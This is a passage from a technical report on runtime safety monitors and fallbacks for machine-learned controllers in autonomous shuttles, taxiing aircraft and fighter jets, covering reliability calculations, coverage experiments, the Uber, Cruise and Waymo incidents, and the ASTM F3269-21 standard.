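The value of q may be higher than the backup's average failure rate, because the conditions that make the controller fail may make the backup fail too. Suppose emergency braking fails 20% of the time on ice and 0.1% of the time elsewhere. If the shuttle spends 1% of its time on ice, the average failure rate is about 0.3%. But if 10% of the controller's failures happen on ice, q is about 2.1%, seven times as high. Developers therefore have to test the backup in the situations where the controller fails, which may be quite different from those in ordinary braking trials.

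### What testing can support

One reason to divide the risk into parts is that each part needs less testing than the whole. If the shuttle drives for T hours without a dangerous failure, its developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/T. Showing directly that the total is below 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour would take almost a million hours without an accident. Showing that FA is below 10⁻⁴ takes 30,000 hours, and showing that q is below 10⁻² takes 300 successful failovers.

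These calculations require tests that represent real operation and a reliable way to tell whether each test succeeded. Even then, Littlewood and Rushby consider testing credible only for showing failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴ per demand. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) found no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rates of machine-learned components.

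PB1 needs a different kind of evidence. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) point out that the final checks on critical aviation software are not expected to find faults, and that finding any would cast serious doubt on how the software was developed. They interpret these checks as raising the probability that the software has no faults. The aviation standard DO-178C lists 71 objectives for the most critical software, and meeting more of them should make assessors more confident.

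Littlewood and Rushby think that values of PB1 between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for simple, formally verified software, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. A valid proof is not enough, because the specification may be wrong. If testing reveals a single missed hazard, the developers can no longer claim that the monitor is perfect, and they have to replace it.

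A PB1 of 10⁻³ might be defensible for the shuttle's short rule that compares distance, speed and braking, but it would be much harder to defend for the program that groups LiDAR returns into objects.

### Refinements and objections

*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) removed the assumption that the assessors' beliefs are independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the resulting rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that FA is below 10⁻⁴ per hour and 95% confident that PB1 is below 10⁻³. FA × PB1 can exceed 10⁻⁷ per hour only if at least one of these claims is wrong, which has a probability of at most 5% + 5%, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the product is below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

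Sinha and colleagues' guarantee for the taxiing aircraft also adds doubts together, but it has no term for fallback failure because their proof assumes that the fallback works whenever the monitor signals in time.

A statement of confidence is weaker than an expected failure rate because it does not limit what happens if the claim is wrong. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor of two protection systems is 95% confident that one fails in fewer than one demand in 100,000, and 95% confident that the other has less than a 1% probability of being imperfect. Without further information, the best upper limit on the expected failure probability is about 0.05, or one demand in 20, because the two 5% doubts might coincide and the systems might then fail every time. If the assessor is also certain that these probabilities are at most 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ respectively, the limit falls to about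 5 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 10,000 times lower.

Because testing cannot distinguish perfect software from software that almost never fails, they also replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that failure is unlikely in the system's lifetime. Quasi-perfect software fails in at most one demand in a million. In the table's illustrative calculation, the assessor starts with a probability of perfection of about 22%.

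| Demands without a failure | Upper limit on the probability of not being perfect | Upper limit on the probability of not being quasi-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| 100,000 | 76.0% | 74.1% |
| 10 million | 76.0% | 0.014% |

Ten million successful tests barely affect the limit for perfection, but they almost rule out software that is not quasi-perfect. Few developers could run that many, and 100,000 tests make little difference to either limit.

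A reviewer objected that assessors who are unwilling to state their complete beliefs may be just as unwilling to state two percentiles, since they face the same legal consequences if they are wrong. Zhao and colleagues reply that stating two percentiles is still easier, and that an assessor who cannot do so should decline to make the claim.

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found a more technical problem. In the version for two protection systems, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect second system fails whenever the first one does. Popov confirms that this assumption stays cautious as long as testing reveals no failures. But if the first system fails in a test and the second one works, the assumption implies that the second is perfect and can never fail, because an imperfect one would have failed too. The shuttle's developers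 can use the assumption to obtain an upper limit, but should not treat it as a fact when updating their beliefs after a test.

### Coverage depends on the controller

Many monitors are plainly imperfect, especially those that have to interpret sensor data. If PB1 is 1, the bound becomes M1 + FA, which gives the monitor no credit at all. Developers of such monitors usually measure coverage instead, the share of hazardous situations in which the monitor and its response prevent the accident. They then calculate

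accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage).

The formula is correct if both figures come from the same controller in the same conditions. It is a mistake to reuse a coverage figure after the controller has changed. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, show mathematically that coverage depends on the controller as well as the monitor. The controller determines which hazards the monitor faces, so the monitor's coverage cannot even be defined without specifying a controller or a range of controllers.

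In an invented example, a controller creates 100 hazards, 80 involving parked cars and 20 involving cyclists. The monitor handles all the parked cars but none of the cyclists, so its coverage is 80% and there are 20 accidents. Further training removes 60 of the hazards with parked cars. Coverage falls to 50%, but there are still 20 accidents, so the vehicle is no less safe. If the training also adds five hazards with cyclists, coverage falls to 44% and there are 25 accidents, even though the controller creates 45 hazards rather than 100.

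Popov and Strigini conclude that a change to the controller is guaranteed not to make the whole system worse only if the controller still correctly handles every situation it handled correctly before. Engineers can sometimes argue that a small repair to conventional software meets this condition, but retraining a neural network changes its behaviour in ways they cannot trace.

The same problem limits fault injection, in which engineers introduce faults and count how many the monitor catches. Popov and Strigini accept this method for some hardware faults. For example, engineers can expose a computer to intense radiation and expect the same mix of faults as in service, at a higher rate. But nobody knows whether artificial software faults resemble real ones, so in principle the monitor's true coverage could be anything from 0 to 100%.

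### When a better controller made the vehicle less safe

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this happens. They trained a neural network to drive a car in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and saved it at five stages of training (C1 to C5). The monitor, which contained no machine learning, tracked obstacles with LiDAR and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to one.

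The team combined 150 trips through the simulated city with four levels of traffic and four random variations, which gave 2,400 scenarios. Each controller first drove every scenario without the monitor. The team recorded its actions and then replayed each trip with the monitor on, allowing it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. A normal second run would have been a poor comparison, because an early false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented it from meeting the same hazard.

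Between C2 and C5, crashes without the monitor became less frequent at every traffic level, but coverage also fell.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
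| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, C5 alone crashed 26% less than C2 alone, but C5 with the monitor crashed 18% more than C2 with the monitor, because the share of hazards that the monitor failed to handle rose from 25% to 40%. A developer who reused the coverage measured with C2 would have underestimated C5's average crash rate by 39%.

The monitor still prevented more than half of the crashes with every controller. Training also made the monitored car safer overall, because C1 had crashed much more often than C2 or C5. But a later improvement to the controller reversed part of that gain, and tests of the controller alone would not have revealed this.

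The experiment has clear limits. Even C5 crashed about once every two or three kilometres, so none of the controllers resembled one fit for the road. All five came from a single course of training, and another might have produced a different pattern. The monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them, so the experiment left out the effects of unnecessary braking. Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With 600 trips per traffic level, the fall in coverage is much too large to be chance, but the 4% rise in crashes in default traffic could easily be chance. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur, and say that it may be common or rare in real vehicles. A safety case therefore cannot assume without evidence that it won't occur.

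### Joint retesting

Terrosi and colleagues recommend a new quantitative assessment of the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned component. This addresses the problem directly but gives up much of the reduction in assurance work that made a separate monitor attractive. The assessment also becomes harder as the controller improves, because dangerous failures become rarer. With an FA of 10⁻⁴ per hour, observing 100 of them would take about a million hours of driving. If the monitor caught 90 of those 100, its true coverage could still be anywhere from about 82% to 95%.

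Simulation makes such numbers practical to obtain. The shuttle's developers could run each new controller through millions of simulated encounters, collect its failures and replay them with the monitor. They would still have to show that the simulator produces the failures that occur on the street. Some researchers already evaluate the two components as a pair. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), for example, measures how much safety a monitor adds to a particular perception component. That is the right quantity to measure, but the result applies only to the pair tested.

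### Bounds that survive a change of controller

Another option is to rely on claims that do not depend on the controller, such as PB1. A perfect monitor would catch the controller's mistakes however they changed, so after the controller is retrained, developers only have to estimate FA again and check that M1 still holds. The proofs of the switching rule have a similar advantage because they cover any command the controller could issue. Both PB1 and the proofs depend on a monitor simple enough to justify the claim. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor failed to prevent at least 24% of the crashes, so it could not have supported such a claim.

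For an imperfect monitor, developers can use its lowest coverage for any hazard category instead of its average coverage. Suppose the shuttle's monitor misses 0.1% of parked cars, 1% of pedestrians and 5% of small dark objects. Whatever mixture of these hazards a new controller creates, the monitor will miss at most 5% of them. But 5% of an FA of 10⁻⁴ is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than the total in the worked example. The 5% limit fails if the miss rate varies widely within a category, for instance if the monitor misses 30% of small dark objects in rain.

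*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) formalizes this idea further for perception. It estimates a range for the probability of detection in each state, then uses the whole range to calculate safety. To keep the total doubt below a chosen limit, it divides that limit equally among the states. With 100 states and a total doubt of 5%, each range needs 99.95% confidence, so the number of tests grows quickly as engineers describe the environment in more detail.

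### Different sensors

Giving the monitor its own sensors is good practice and could substantially reduce M1 in the worked example. If a radar unit lowered M1 from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, the total would fall from 3.1 to 2.2 accidents per million hours.

Giving the monitor a different sensor from the controller does not solve the problem of changing coverage. The monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment had a different sensor, and its coverage still fell. Separate sensors prevent one broken or dirty device from giving both components bad data, but a situation can still be difficult for both. For example, a child who runs out from behind a parked van is hidden from cameras, LiDAR and most radar until it may be too late to brake.

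The shuttle's developers would probably combine all three approaches. They could rely on proof for the short braking rule, measure the coverage of the LiDAR software with each new controller, and add a second type of sensor. Their safety case would then have to specify what they must repeat after retraining:

| Figure | Evidence before release | After retraining the controller |
|---|---|---|
| FA, the controller's dangerous failures | 30,000 representative hours without one | Repeat the test. |
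| PB1, for the braking rule | Proof and independent review | Keep the evidence if the rule and its code are unchanged. |
| Coverage of the LiDAR software | Replays of this controller's failures | Collect new failures and repeat the replays. |
| M1, shared mechanisms | Common-cause analysis; tests with dirt and power cuts | Check whether the controller now relies on different sensors. |
| q, failed failovers | 300 failovers from situations in which the controller failed | Repeat if it now fails in other situations. |
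| Harmful false alarms | Recordings of uneventful driving | Repeat, because a bolder controller may trigger more alarms. |

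## Monitors and failovers in practice: taxiing aircraft, fighter jets and robotaxis

The shuttle is hypothetical, so its monitor and brakes work as well as the example requires. Real aircraft and cars with similar safeguards have worse sensors, distracted operators and electrical faults. Investigators have closely examined several of them.

### The Collins taxi prototype

On Boeing's experimental Deep Taxi platform, a neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway centreline so that it can steer itself. Collins Aerospace and partners including Stanford University and the Kestrel Institute built runtime assurance around that network with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists two goals for the prototype. The aircraft must stay on the runway or taxiway, and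 it should rarely stop on the runway unnecessarily.

Three monitors estimate the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance from the centreline, without using the neural network. A fourth checks the network's input.

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the GPS velocity over time | Preferred source |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate; also corrects the GPS monitor's position |
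| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When GPS and vision are both missing; starts from their best estimate |
| Confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | Allows recovery after a temporary slowdown or stop |

The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow fastest. As an illustration, a constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s would put the GPS monitor 3 metres off after a minute. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² would put the inertial monitor half a metre off after 10 seconds but 18 metres off after a minute, so it can bridge only a short gap.

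A selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then compares the aircraft's current position, and where it would stop if it braked, with the edges of the runway, and issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some full stops.

SLOW can reduce how far the aircraft drifts sideways before it stops. Suppose the aircraft points 10 degrees away from the centreline and brakes at 2 m/s² without correcting its heading. From 10 m/s, it needs 25 metres to stop and drifts 4.3 metres sideways. From 5 m/s, it drifts only 1.1 metres.

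The team modelled the architecture formally and used the tool AGREE to check that the components' contracts fit together. A contract states what a component guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. The team also generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness, and used another tool, Resolute, to build the safety argument from the architecture model.

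These proofs support the claim that the switching logic does what its designers specified, but they assume the monitors' accuracy and the braking performance. If the GPS monitor underestimates its own error, the selector will choose the wrong estimate even if its logic is correct. The monitors are also less independent than they appear in the table. The vision monitor corrects the GPS monitor, and either can supply the inertial monitor's starting point, so if the vision monitor locked onto an old painted line, the mistake could pass into all three. This risk is inferred from the design, and nobody has reported such a failure.

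The team deliberately used badly trained networks in the demonstrations. One was trained only on morning images and then used to taxi at 4 p.m. Another was trained only on afternoon images and used to taxi at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs or the rates of missed hazards and false alarms, so the demonstrations show that the mechanism works against a gross defect but don't measure its coverage. Cofer also raises a more basic doubt about whether engineers can always find monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

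*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later Collins project on avoiding collisions in flight, in which a neural network and a conventional backup each propose a route around another aircraft. The runtime assurance predicts where both routes would lead, compares them with the other aircraft's predicted path, and selects one. The backup's route is therefore checked before the system relies on it. The taxi prototype's HALT command needs this check less because stopping is so simple. The demonstrations included a moving weather cell and an intentionally defective network.

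The check was worth having. Formal analysis of a collision-avoidance network from Boeing showed that the network always turned away from an aircraft flying dangerously close in the same direction, but not always from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that learned taxiing has also been demonstrated on a real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, in a joint project with the European aviation regulator.

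### NASA's monitor for centreline tracking

He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, instead investigated the conditions under which such a network fails. Their system also estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from a camera, here mounted on the wing, and they ran it in the flight simulator X-Plane. Each simulated run down the runway took about three minutes, so they could not try every combination of conditions. Their tool, SYSAI, fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next runs near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, where a new result is most informative.

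One analysis varied the aircraft's starting position and heading and mapped the starts from which it stayed within 40 feet of the centreline. Another varied the time of day. The network was trained on images taken at 9 a.m. It performed satisfactorily in the morning and better around noon, but after 2 p.m. the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway and the system effectively stopped working. Because of this, He and Schumann added a monitored condition that permits operation only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. The upper limit is half an hour after they say the decline starts, so a safety case would have to justify it.

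The R2U2 monitor evaluates this rule and about thirty others, using data read once per second. For example, if the aircraft is already more than a set distance right of the centreline, it must not point further right for more than 10 consecutive seconds. Other rules detect a frozen network output, an output that jumps around, and an aircraft that weaves along the runway.

Many of these rules take the offset and heading from the network itself. If the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is centred, the rule about drifting right won't trigger even as the aircraft leaves the runway. Rules about the camera, the time or an implausible output might still trigger, but none of them measures the aircraft's true position throughout the run. The Collins monitors estimate that position independently, so their detection claim is much easier to defend.

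Unlike the Collins prototype, the NASA design carries two networks and can switch between them before resorting to an assured fallback. When dirt covered part of the simulated lens, one network did very well overall but failed badly if the dirt was in certain places. The other did worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to it when it detects dirt in one of those places.

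This keeps the aircraft moving, but the commands now come from another unverified network. He and Schumann say the monitor assures that this network performs safely. That claim rests on regions that SYSAI estimated in simulation, which are weaker evidence than a conventional backup could have.

The published rules also contain a small mismatch that shows why specifications need review. One formula sets a maximum speed, but the sentence explaining it repeats the description of the minimum-speed rule.

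### The fighter jet that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is the best-known runtime assurance system in routine service. It guards against failures of the human pilot, who performs the primary function. A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or lose track of which way is up, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities.

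According to SOFREP, a military news site, the system predicts collisions by continuously comparing the aircraft's expected trajectory with a terrain profile built from stored elevation data. If a collision is imminent and the pilot does not respond, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The system contains no machine learning.

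The height needed for the pull-up defines the recoverable set. In a steady pull at n times gravity, a cautious estimate of the turn radius is v²/((n − 1)g), and an aircraft diving at angle γ loses a height of

v²(1 − cos γ)/((n − 1)g).

An aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 250 m/s loses about 470 metres of altitude while pulling out at five times gravity. It loses another 177 metres for each second of delay before the pull-out, including the time to roll upright. A system that needed one second would have to act about 640 metres above the terrain, plus a margin for errors in the elevation data and the aircraft's position.

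Acting earlier would give better protection against hitting the ground but would interfere more with pilots, who fly low and steeply on purpose. Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for fighters, includes a design rule that the system should activate only when necessary to avoid a collision. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) adds that the system waits until after the point where a human pilot would have pulled up. An alert pilot therefore hardly ever notices it. The rule keeps false alarms low by giving up most of the time margin, which is defensible only because the manoeuvre is short, well tested and the same every time.

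The number of saves has grown slowly since the Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports what was then considered the fourth confirmed one. The laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli branch repeated the higher figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

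Counting an event as a save means judging what would have happened otherwise. That judgement is very strong when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, and somewhat weaker when the pilot was disoriented and might have recovered at the last moment. For those cases, the record supports the claims that the trigger came in time and that the backup worked.

### When the backup loses power too

An F-16 that crashed near Osan Air Base in South Korea on 6 May 2023 shows how the availability claim can fail. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* traces the accident to a partial loss of electrical power 11 seconds after take-off, in thick cloud. The power loss corrupted the aircraft's attitude data (pitch and roll). At the same moment, the aircraft signalled an Auto-GCAS failure, which also disabled a recovery function that the pilot can activate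 by hand.

The main horizon display kept moving and showed no fault. A little over a minute later, its pitch reading jumped by 18 degrees in less than a second while the pilot was commanding the nose down. The displays went on showing false readings, unlike those on Flight 903, which had rejected true readings as implausible. The pilot could not reconcile the main and standby instruments, lost orientation and descended out of the cloud too low to recover. The pilot ejected at 710 feet above the ground and survived with minor injuries.

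The board named the power loss and the weather as the causes, but could not determine what had interrupted the power because the crash had destroyed the aircraft. It did not attribute the crash to the absence of Auto-GCAS, and any claim that a working system would have saved the aircraft is an inference. Auto-GCAS relies on accurate attitude data. With corrupted data, an automatic roll and pull could have flown the aircraft into the ground, so switching off may have been the safest response.

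The established facts are enough to inform a safety case, because they show that one electrical fault both misled the pilot and disabled the protection against that error. Following NASA's recommendation that whatever disables the primary function must not disable the backup would have required a separate power supply and source of attitude data.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) uses barrier functions to automatically protect the VISTA F-16, a research jet. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluates a NASA design for light aircraft, measuring protection and nuisance separately.

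### Uber in Tempe: a second of deliberate delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system, and one operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 accident report.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
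|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is likely and starts a one-second delay. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. The system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel. |
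| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But the system discarded its record of her earlier movement whenever it changed how it classified her, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design also made no allowance for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

Uber had introduced the delay, called action suppression, because of false alarms. It gave the system one second to confirm the hazard or the operator to take over. If braking at up to 7 m/s² could no longer prevent the collision, the system alerted the operator instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

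A rough calculation shows that the timing claim had failed before the delay began. When the system recognised the danger, Herzberg was about 22 metres ahead, and the car needed about 26 metres to stop at 7 m/s², so the state was already outside the recoverable set. Immediate full braking could still have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h, if the brakes had acted without lag. The car could have stopped if it had braked 2.6 seconds before impact, when it had about 50 metres left.

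The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations are good evidence that Uber had removed an effective backup, although they cannot establish what would have happened that night.

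The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking at a phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators, and its lack of measures to keep them from becoming complacent about the automation. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

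The safety argument had assumed that a human backup would always be available and able to respond within about a second. Nobody had evidence for that assumption, and much research suggested otherwise. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

### Cruise in San Francisco: leaving a safe stop

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

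Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, and published both in January 2024. Exponent found that the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The failover plan for side impacts required the car to leave the traffic lane. A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the software did not classify or track them as part of a person. The car stopped again only when it detected abnormal wheel movement.

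The brakes, steering and switching logic all carried out the software's commands. But the safety case falsely claimed that the car could identify the type of collision it had been in and that moving to the kerb afterwards was safe. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, the car left a standstill and passed through states outside S.

The designers preferred pulling over because it is usually better than blocking a lane. But pulling over safely depends on knowing what is around the car, and that information becomes unreliable after a collision. A person under the car is hidden from most of its sensors, and a damaged sensor may report nothing. A defensible rule would keep the car still after any contact until it or a remote operator has positive evidence that nobody is underneath or beside it. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still after a collision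 like this one.

The shuttle's plan has the same weakness. Its LiDAR could show free space at the kerb and miss someone lying against a wheel. The row for emergency braking should therefore include a rule that the shuttle stays where it is after any impact, even if another trigger would send it to the kerb.

### Waymo in the dark: when a whole fleet asks for help

The failovers described so far each involved one vehicle. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at or in the affected junctions, some long enough to hold up traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

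Waymo published an explanation three days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting. This is the company's own account, and no independent investigation supports it, unlike the Tempe findings, which came from an NTSB investigation.

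This could happen without any car malfunctioning. Each one stopped and requested help when its software had low confidence about a situation, as its designers intended. The claim that someone would promptly answer requests from the whole fleet did not hold.

In a hypothetical service, ten remote workers who each need a minute per request can answer 600 requests an hour. If 100 requests arrive per hour on a normal day, hardly anyone waits. If 300 cars ask for help within a few minutes, the last one waits about half an hour and may be blocking the road that the recovery crew needs. A failure rate per vehicle does not reveal such surges, because 300 stops give the same average whether they are spread over a year or happen in one evening.

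Simultaneous failover is a common-cause failure across vehicles. A power cut, a lost mobile network, a faulty map or a bad software update can make all the vehicles fail over at once, and they then need the same workers, crews and kerb space. In the risk calculation, q, the probability that the failover fails, therefore rises with the number of other vehicles failing over at the same moment. The shuttle's developers assumed that a crew would arrive within 30 minutes. With 50 shuttles and two crews, that assumption would be wrong in any citywide event.

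Waymo said it would give its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and would improve its emergency procedures. Fewer requests to remote workers mean a shorter queue, but the change also moves responsibility from those workers back to the driving software, which then needs stronger evidence that it is safe. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings ended in a collision, they would show only that the collision rate was below about 1 in 2,300 crossings, at 95% confidence. Humans also confirmed some of the crossings, so not all of them tested the software alone.

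Other remedies leave the check in place. Developers can give each car a safe default if no answer comes, such as clearing the junction before it asks. They can also stop new trips as soon as requests rise abnormally, and rehearse the failure of an entire district instead of a single car.

### Why cases cannot supply the rates

To calculate the coverage of Auto-GCAS, an analyst would need the number of times an equipped aircraft was about to hit the ground, including the times the system failed to prevent it. The published counts contain only the saves. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but even twelve saves with no misses would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true coverage as low as 78%. An analyst would also have to decide whether to count the loss at Osan as a miss, because the aircraft had reported the system's failure about two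 and a half minutes before the pilot ejected.

Crashes can also be hard to classify when a monitor is still being installed. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two fatal F-16 crashes into the ground or sea in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had only just begun to install the system. Without knowing whether either aircraft had it, we can't count these deaths as failures of the monitor or as evidence of the need for one.

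The Cruise collision alone gives only a very rough estimate of how often such collisions happen. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a driver, and one event in that distance is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate anywhere from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. That range is plausible, but it depends on the company's analysis, since the collision alone could not have produced it.

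The known cases are also a biased sample. Investigators examine crashes, manufacturers publicise rescues, and a monitor that misses a hazard on an empty road leaves no record. Two well-documented robotaxi failures and a dozen rescued fighter jets therefore don't show that failover works better in the air than on the road.

A single counterexample can still refute a general claim, however rarely the situation occurs. Before October 2023, an engineer might have written in a safety case that pulling over after a minor collision is always at least as safe as standing still, and supported the claim with thousands of uneventful pullovers. An incident that month showed that the claim was false.

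## What standards and regulators ask, before and after release

Whether the shuttle's developers must produce a safety case depends on whether the requirement comes from a law or regulation, a voluntary standard, or research guidance. A law or regulation binds everyone who wants to operate where it applies. A voluntary standard binds developers only if a regulator, customer or insurer requires it. Research guidance, such as NASA's recommendations on runtime assurance, is not binding, though it may influence later rules.

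The most specific requirements for monitors and backups are in a voluntary aviation standard. New international rules for automated road vehicles will be legally binding, but they focus on the overall safety case and largely leave monitor design to the manufacturer.

### What ASTM F3269-21 requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269-21, describes a runtime assurance design for drones that may also suit parts of crewed aircraft. ASTM listed it as the active edition in 2026. The standard applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through the accepted aviation assurance processes, such as a neural network or an off-the-shelf car component. An appendix on ground-collision avoidance treats the human pilot as the complex function.

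Sentences with "shall" are mandatory for anyone who claims compliance, and sentences with "should" are recommendations. The main mandatory requirements are:

| Component | What the designer must ensure |
|---|---|
| Input manager | It cleans all untrusted data, checks all data for consistency, and reports how accurate, precise, frequent and late its outputs are. |
| Monitor | It watches continuously, detects behaviour that will take the system out of its safe state, and selects exactly one source of commands at any moment. |
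| Switch | It obeys only the monitor and passes on commands from exactly one source. |
| Backup | It uses only data from the input manager, has commands ready when the monitor selects it, and keeps the system within its predefined bounds. |

The consistency check uses a model of how the machine behaves to compare independent measurements. If the shuttle's wheels indicate 14 metres per second and a lamp post ahead gets closer at only 9, the check shows that one measurement must be wrong but not which one.

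An earlier draft of the ASTM F3269 standard sent the complex function's output directly to the monitor. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped draft the standard, report in their paper *ASTM F3269* that the working group was debating whether to send the output through the input manager first. The published edition sends it through the input manager. Without this step, a malformed number from a faulty network could crash the monitor meant to catch the fault.

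ASTM uses two limits. The outer limit, called the predefined bounds, separates acceptable states from unacceptable ones. The inner limit is the threshold at which the monitor hands control to the backup. For the shuttle, the outer limit might be two metres from an obstacle, and the inner limit might be the distance at which braking has to begin. Between the two limits, the backup is in control and the system is still safe. If the system crosses the outer limit, the runtime assurance has failed, even if nobody is hurt.

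The designer must also quantify every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The shuttle's half-second latency budget covers only part of this period, because it ends when the brakes take effect.

### Coverage as a region

ASTM defines coverage differently from the share of hazards that a monitor and its response prevent. In F3269-21 it is a region of the operating domain:

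C = (B₁ ∪ … ∪ B_m) ∩ (M₁ ∪ … ∪ M_n).

Each B is the set of conditions in which one backup provably keeps the system safe, and each M is the set in which one monitor provably detects misbehaviour. Coverage is the set of conditions that fall in at least one B and at least one M. The designer must calculate this region and ensure that the system uses runtime assurance only inside it. The standard does not address what happens outside it, so a developer needs other guidance for the branch of the safety case that deals with leaving the operating domain.

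The formula can overstate protection if designers combine monitors for different hazards in one calculation. Suppose the shuttle's LiDAR monitor fails in dense fog but its grip monitor still works. The formula could count a foggy, ice-free street as covered because one monitor and one backup work there, although nothing would detect a parked car. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a stricter condition, which requires that a monitor can detect the misbehaviour and trigger a *suitable* backup at every operating point. Calculating a separate region for each hazard would satisfy this condition.

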